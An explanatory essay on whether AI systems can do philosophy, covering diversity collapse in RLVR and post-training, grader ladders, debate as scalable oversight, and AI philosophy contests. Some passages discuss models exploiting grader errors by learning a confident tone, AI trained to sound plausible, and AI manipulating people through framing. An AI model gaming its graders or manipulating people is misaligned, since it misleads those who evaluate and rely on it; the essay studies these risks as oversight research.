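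Training can improve a model's first attempts while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that a trained model solved leg-counting puzzles 28% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 4% for the original. After 1,024 attempts, the original had solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model only 30%. In the study's main comparisons, the trained models still solved 93–99% of the problems the originals could solve, so the losses were fairly small. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that making a trained model's output more random did not close the gap with the original over many attempts.

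Too much training may cause this narrowing. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 20 passes through the same mathematical problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained it only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems than the original within 256 attempts on difficult tests. RLVR can therefore extend what a model can solve, and the narrowing depends partly on how developers use it.

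### Which stage of training removes variety

RLVR may not be the main source of the problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through each stage of training. At each stage, it measured how much 16 generated answers to each question differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

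| Version | Imitating written answers | Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the variety disappeared when the models learned to imitate answers. The Think version, which lost the most at this stage, had imitated answers from just two other models. Its answers to a set of questions about contested values lost 78% of their variety by the end of training. These answers still often contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a range of views or incoherence.

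This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that RLVR directly narrows a model's answers. But RLVR helped train both models that Think copied, so it may have narrowed Think's answers indirectly, as the blog post also suggests. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because their training changed them so little. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 56% for the original model.

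Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so losing it was an improvement. On one coding test, correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the fall in variety. In mathematics, it accounted for 57–64%. This share can't be calculated for questions about contested values, because nobody can sort the answers into correct and incorrect ones.

Cooper's comparison of reasoning models provides a little evidence about philosophy itself. In four of the ten pairs, the reasoning version was a separately trained model. It ranked critiques slightly better than the other version in three of these pairs and slightly worse in the fourth. So reasoning training did not noticeably harm the ability to evaluate arguments, but the comparison did not measure the ability to propose them.

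To test that, the blog post suggests that developers keep copies of a model from before and after each kind of training and have trained philosophers grade each copy's best attempt out of many. They could check whether it identifies the false premise in a question such as "why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?", since he proved no such thing. The post's author knows of no such comparison. The stages would also be hard to separate because developers often mix them.

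A wider range of ideas is also less useful in philosophy than in mathematics, where a program can pick out the one correct answer in a thousand. Suppose an earlier version of a model proposes 1,000 counterexamples to a definition, and ten are good. A judge with the error rates estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 in the counterexample game would keep about nine of the good ones and 466 of the bad ones. A philosopher would then have to read all 475 to find the nine.

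## Proposals for machines that surpass their human graders

A philosopher who grades a model's essays can read only so many of them, and may not recognize one that is better than anything they could write. The amount of text to read is already a problem. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a prototype that answers philosophical questions about AI research. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) reports that it uses about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. If all of that were prose, and a token averaged three-quarters of a word, reading it would take about 12,500 people eight hours a day.

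Pensatura divides a question into tasks, such as finding sources, developing arguments and answering objections, and keeps the results for later inquiries. Each argument lists its premises and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion, so a critic can attack either. Lean checks the arguments written in formal language. Clay wants the system to challenge the best philosophers and eventually outdo any human team, but asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success.

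### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes starting with human graders and then replacing them:

1. Philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade a model's answers.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the model until it is somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. That model grades the next one, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The graders are supposed to reward good reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. They may still mark an essay down for a bad enough conclusion, since someone who concludes that the Earth is flat has probably reasoned badly.

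The plan assumes that, at every level, a grader can recognize better philosophy than it can produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to match it. A commenter on Forethought's site replied that this is "not at all obvious" as a general rule.

The assumption is plausible for some tasks. Few people could have invented Gettier's cases, but most philosophers saw their force once they had read them. For other tasks, recognizing a good answer may be as hard as finding one. To confirm that a chess move is the best available, a player has to compare it with the alternatives, which is also how players find the best move. Similarly, to confirm that an argument has no good reply, a grader has to look for the best reply. So the ladder should work better for single objections than for whole theories, though the human raters in the counterexample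 game often disagreed even about single objections.

Bentham's Bulldog also worries that skill might not favour any particular answer. Perhaps the ideal Kantian is as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. The ladder would then produce better and better defenders of both views without showing which is right. Bentham's Bulldog doubts this, because people seem to know some things, such as that the external world is real, even though the alternatives are consistent.

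Newer and larger models are usually better at grading philosophical critiques, an ability the higher steps of the ladder depend on. But Cooper and colleagues warn that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

The evidence from science is less encouraging. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any quality. The models gave almost everything a fairly good score, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly. The models also rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. On a ladder, this preference could pass from each grader to the next.

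A noisy grader can still be useful. Suppose a grader picks its favourite from 1,000 essays, and that both its grades and the essays' true quality follow bell curves. Then, in standard deviations above the average,

expected quality of the favourite = r × expected highest grade

where r is the correlation between grades and quality. The highest of 1,000 grades should be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.35, the favourite would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average, or better than roughly 87% of the essays.

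This calculation treats the grader's errors as fixed noise. A model that trains on the grades can learn what causes the errors and exploit them, as the model in the DeepMind experiment did when it learned a confident tone. Errors can also build up over many steps. If each model has an independent 95% chance of being a better philosopher than the one before, the chance that all ten of ten steps are improvements is about 60%. A later model might correct an earlier mistake, but its grader may have been trained to reward that mistake.

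### Choosing a way of thinking by its results elsewhere

A plan from Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, relies less on philosophers' grades. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. One might accept verdicts on cases like Smith's, while another might give them up for a simpler theory. The systems could also differ in how closely they require a theory to fit the data and how they reason from what they can observe to what they can't.

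Developers would test all the systems on questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the system that did best and trust its answers.

This assumes that a good way of forming beliefs about checkable questions also works for questions that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog suggests it may not, because success in science might mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might require starting from the right intuitions.

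The tests may also fail to detect the differences that matter. Suppose two systems differ only in how much weight they give to the judgement that a pig's pain is bad. They would prove the same theorems and make almost the same forecasts, so their scores would be about equal, but they could give opposite answers about experiments on pigs.

The formula for the essays also shows how much depends on the assumption. The best of 20 systems should score about 1.9 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions. If the correlation between these scores and philosophical ability is 0.5, the top scorer should be about 0.9 standard deviations above average at philosophy. If the correlation is zero, picking the top scorer should be no better than picking a system at random.

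In the comments on Forethought's site, a reader argued that developers should try to adjust for differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects. One reply suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. The reader thought this was an improvement but wanted something more, because good reasoning involves more than extending a pattern from labelled examples. One can also ask whether the rules a system follows are plausible in themselves.

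That would bring back the human judgement the plan was meant to avoid. But philosophers would have to assess only a few rules, which they could discuss for years, instead of thousands of answers.

### Whether philosophy needs its own abilities

In June 2023, Dai doubted that the same methods would work for science and philosophy. Dai was responding to a prediction that AI would make cross-examination, consistency checks and forecasting so easy that people would come to agree on a wide range of questions, including philosophical ones. Dai argued that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods of the two look different, at least on the surface, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both.

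Another participant pointed out that Dai is good at both philosophy and technical work such as cryptography, and suggested that perhaps both depend on intelligence and careful thinking, which a machine could have. Dai replied that cryptographers need a great deal of these qualities to survive in their field, but most are not particularly good philosophers. Dai suggested that philosophers also need good philosophical intuitions, but had little idea what those consist of.

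These are a few people's impressions, and the cryptographers may never have practised philosophy. The tests on rated critiques give each side some support, since more capable models usually did better but extra reasoning typically didn't help.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, develops the case against Dai. Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If philosophers' methods overlap heavily with those of other sciences, as he claims, then an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. He also claims that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than through a few visionaries, in which case many copies of an AI could divide the work among themselves. The post nevertheless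 concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

A commenter on the post asks why, if philosophy is just another science, nobody has anything like Solomonoff induction for it. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It gives each program a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then discards programs that conflict with new data. No computer could carry it out in full, but it is a fairly precise account of what it means to learn from evidence. Mathematicians have something similar in logic and set theory.

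The comparison shows that people understand philosophy less well than science. It does not show that machines can't do philosophy, because scientists made discoveries for centuries before anyone formulated Solomonoff induction. A difference in feedback seems more important. An AI that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at engineering, and its developers would notice, but a false theory of right and wrong need not make an AI any worse at engineering.

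### Agreement among differently built systems

If separate systems are all getting closer to the truth, their answers should become more alike. Bentham's Bulldog therefore suggests training several lines of models, comparing their answers and trusting the ones they agree on. Developers could also compare the ladder's answers with those from Shulman's plan. Agreement between such different approaches would be better evidence than agreement between two models that learned from the same graders.

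This test assumes that the systems wouldn't agree on something false. Correlated errors weaken any panel, but agreement can mislead even when systems make mistakes independently, if they tend to give the same wrong answer. Suppose that two such systems are each right 60% of the time on questions with five possible answers. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four, they will both be right 36% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 90% chance of being right. But if one wrong answer is so plausible that both systems give it whenever they are wrong, they will agree on it 16% of the time, and the chance that an agreed answer is right falls to 69%.

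Philosophical questions may often have tempting wrong answers, particularly if Williamson is right about shared heuristics. Developers could test whether systems give such answers by using puzzles whose obvious answer is known to be false. If systems with different training all gave the obvious answer to the same puzzles, their agreement on other questions would deserve less trust.

Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because one system might have found the truth while the others were still wrong, or there might be no single right answer.

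### Teaching models a human way of reasoning

Carlsmith wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He compares philosophy to applying a concept beyond the cases from which one learned it. For example, people have some idea what counts as honesty between friends, but must work out what honesty requires of a machine that can predict how its listener will react to every sentence.

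Carlsmith thinks the right way to extend some concepts may be specific to humans. Different species might well agree on how to argue that a new technology is safe, because the technology either causes a disaster or doesn't, but they might never agree on how to extend their moral concepts. If so, teaching an AI ethics would be more like bringing it up in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics.

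His methods are mostly ones that developers could also use for other work that is hard to check:

- Collect examples of excellent human philosophy. He is especially interested in people applying a principle to a new case in the course of making a decision, which academic papers seldom record.
- Train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, forecasting and sensitivity to language.
- Have the best human philosophers grade the reasoning, including reasoning that they could not have produced.
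- Use AI to help people evaluate work that is beyond them, which researchers call scalable oversight.
- Let models reflect on their principles, and perhaps modify themselves in a secure setting, and study where they end up.
- Inspect a model's internal workings to see whether it reasons in a way people trust.
- Use AI to improve all of these methods.

Human graders may be least able to help with manipulation, one of Carlsmith's main examples. An AI might know that a person would give opposite answers depending on how it described a case. It can't settle whether a description is manipulative just by asking the person, because it has to choose a description to ask the question. The experiments in which wording and order changed philosophers' verdicts suggest that the same problem would arise with experts.

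Dai raised five objections in a comment on the essay. Besides the doubts about human grading and scalable oversight, they are:

- Examples and grades from people are slow and expensive to produce, and nothing trustworthy lies underneath them. AIs might overtake humans at most things while their philosophy lagged behind or became distorted. By then it could be too late to stop.
- An AI might seem philosophically competent but lack some important part of what human philosophers do.
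- Philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong. Developers would seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or find some compromise. Dai finds none of these acceptable.

Dai later added that AIs might still bring about a pause if they realized they were bad at philosophy and understood how dangerous this was. Dai expects them to lack this insight by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them this insight than philosophical ability.

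In his essay, Carlsmith partly answers the worry about timing. He argues that many philosophical mistakes do no lasting harm, that an unsure AI can often ask people, and that most of the worst behaviour, such as killing everyone, is easy to recognize as wrong. Developers could therefore first build AIs that are safe in obvious ways, then use them to work on the harder questions. He admits that this may not work for manipulation, because people would already be relying on AIs that could manipulate them. He says less about whose philosophy to use. He accepts that different people might endorse different methods and takes no strong position on which to choose.

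### Debate before a judge

Debate is a form of scalable oversight that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who could not settle the question alone, and training rewards the copy that wins. If each argument has ten possible replies, an exchange of six moves could go a million ways. The judge has to read only one of them, because each debater chooses the reply it predicts will be strongest.

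The method assumes that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. For example, when Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, an opponent could have pointed out the flaw in the critique, and Opus might then have corrected its judgment.

Experiments have had some success on questions with known answers. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate two possible answers to a question about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is evidence that rewarding persuasion does not always lead people away from the truth.

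The debaters in that study could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Philosophers rarely have anything so decisive to quote. A judge of a philosophical debate can usually read the same texts as the debaters, so the judge's disadvantage is a lack of skill. Another study from 2024, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, included tasks where the judge had all the information the debaters had. On those tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

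These studies counted how often the judge was right, which is possible only if the researchers know the answers. In a debate about experiments on pigs, researchers could measure whether the judges changed their minds or came to agree, but not whether they got closer to the truth. A reasonable next step would be to hold debates about philosophical errors that experts have already identified, such as invalid proofs and refuted definitions. A proof assistant could settle disputes about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, much as the program settled disputes about quotations.

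A fixed number of rounds is another problem. If Dai is right that no fixed number would settle every philosophical question, a debate that stops after six rounds may favour a side that a seventh would have refuted. In the comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai called the results of scalable oversight "underwhelming so far" and expected it to face special difficulties in philosophy.

### Training for what sounds right

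Dai objects that rewarding an AI for the answers people find most plausible would make it harder to tell whether the AI is any good at philosophy. People would normally find out by reading its arguments and seeing whether they make sense, but the AI would have been trained to produce arguments that seem to make sense to people. This is one reason to share Dai's doubts about human evaluation under superhuman optimization.

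Another reason for caution is that people who started with much the same confusion have come to find very different philosophies plausible, depending on which ideas they encountered. Dai's examples are the analytic tradition dominant in English-speaking universities, the continental tradition associated with France and Germany, and the philosophies that developed outside the West. A persuasive enough AI might lead people to any of these, or to something worse, and they would feel at each step that they were learning.

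Dai would prefer to train an AI with a method that does not directly reward plausibility, but that people have independent reasons to expect will make the AI good at philosophy. They could then use the plausibility of its answers to detect errors in the training. A test like this stays informative only while nobody trains the AI to pass it.

One critic in the discussion doubted that several ways of training an AI to do good philosophy would succeed. Imitating human philosophers probably wouldn't produce good enough answers. Training on questions where people are already confident would work only if the ability carried over to other questions. Rewarding consistency amounts to rewarding one kind of plausibility. The critic also suggested training an AI in an environment where doing good philosophy helps it succeed at something else, but had no idea what that environment would look like. Dai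 found this interesting and suggested trying many environments to see whether any produced something like philosophy.

According to the critic, every method ultimately selects for what some judge thinks is good, and people do the same when they choose among their own ideas. The danger comes from a large gap in ability between the system producing the answers and whoever judges them.

That seems right, and it favours the ladder, where each grader is only slightly less capable than the model it grades. But keeping the gap small at every step doesn't help if the philosophers at the bottom rewarded the wrong things.

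### Finding results that philosophers already have

A more direct test would hide a known philosophical result from a model and see whether the model finds it. One version would train a model only on text from before Gettier's paper, though the model might fail just because it had much less training text. A better test would ask a model trained on text from before 2016 to find the mistake that Thomas found in Arrhenius's published proof. The model could read the proof, and graders would know exactly which step was wrong. Philosophers could also test current models on new results before publishing them.

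Such tests would measure whether a model can match philosophers. To surpass them, it has to find something they missed but can confirm. The prover Leo-II did this on a small scale when it found the contradiction in Gödel's axioms. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) wrote in October that there were no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem, but was optimistic that they would come. Philosophical questions depend on one another across many areas, so the answer to a question about what exists may depend on language, knowledge or physics. AI systems can search all of these areas at once, translate published theories into formal languages and look for counterexamples on a scale no person could manage.

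Strohmaier expects the best results where checks are available, such as in decision theory and formal epistemology, which studies knowledge and belief with mathematical tools. Elsewhere, AI could help show which positions can reach a stable equilibrium. More computing power would always let AI generate more candidates, but how much philosophers gain from them will depend on how well people or machines can pick out the good ones.

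### The AI Philosophy Competition

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell have organized a contest to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", as Justin Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Request from an AI*. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. An AI had to write most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to explain how they produced the essay. The judges, who include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Daniel Greco, will award $6,000 for the three best essays, and a further $5,000 is available for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

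The judging can measure how good expert philosophers think the best AI essays are, but not how good a typical one is, because an entrant could generate hundreds and submit the best three. It also won't show directly how AI compares with people, since the competition has no category for human essays. The choice of judges could also affect the results. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls them a good panel but notes a skew towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. A winning essay in formal epistemology would be weak evidence of how well AI can do ethics.

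The entrants' accounts of their methods may be more useful than the ranking. They could show whether the best essays came from fixing temporary weaknesses of current models, such as bad prose, or from techniques that would also help much better models do philosophy. Publishing the grades each expert judge gave before conferring would also let readers see how far the judges agreed.

Weinberg's *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (2026) describes another contest, a one-time prize in the philosophy of mind, that will hide more from its judges. Authors may choose whether to use AI, but they must remove anything that would reveal whether they used it or which model they used. If enough people enter without using AI, the organizers could compare the two groups' scores. However, authors will decide for themselves whether their use of AI was significant enough to report, and those who write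 without it may prefer the foundation's traditional prize.

Hiding the source matters because philosophers' standards may change as AI improves. Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymized answers and discussed what AI can do. As the scholars came to recognize AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standard so that AI would still fall short, or they may have learned from the AI's answers that formal competence is a smaller part of philosophy than they had thought. Researchers could investigate this by giving philosophers the same essays and telling only half of the philosophers that an AI was the author.
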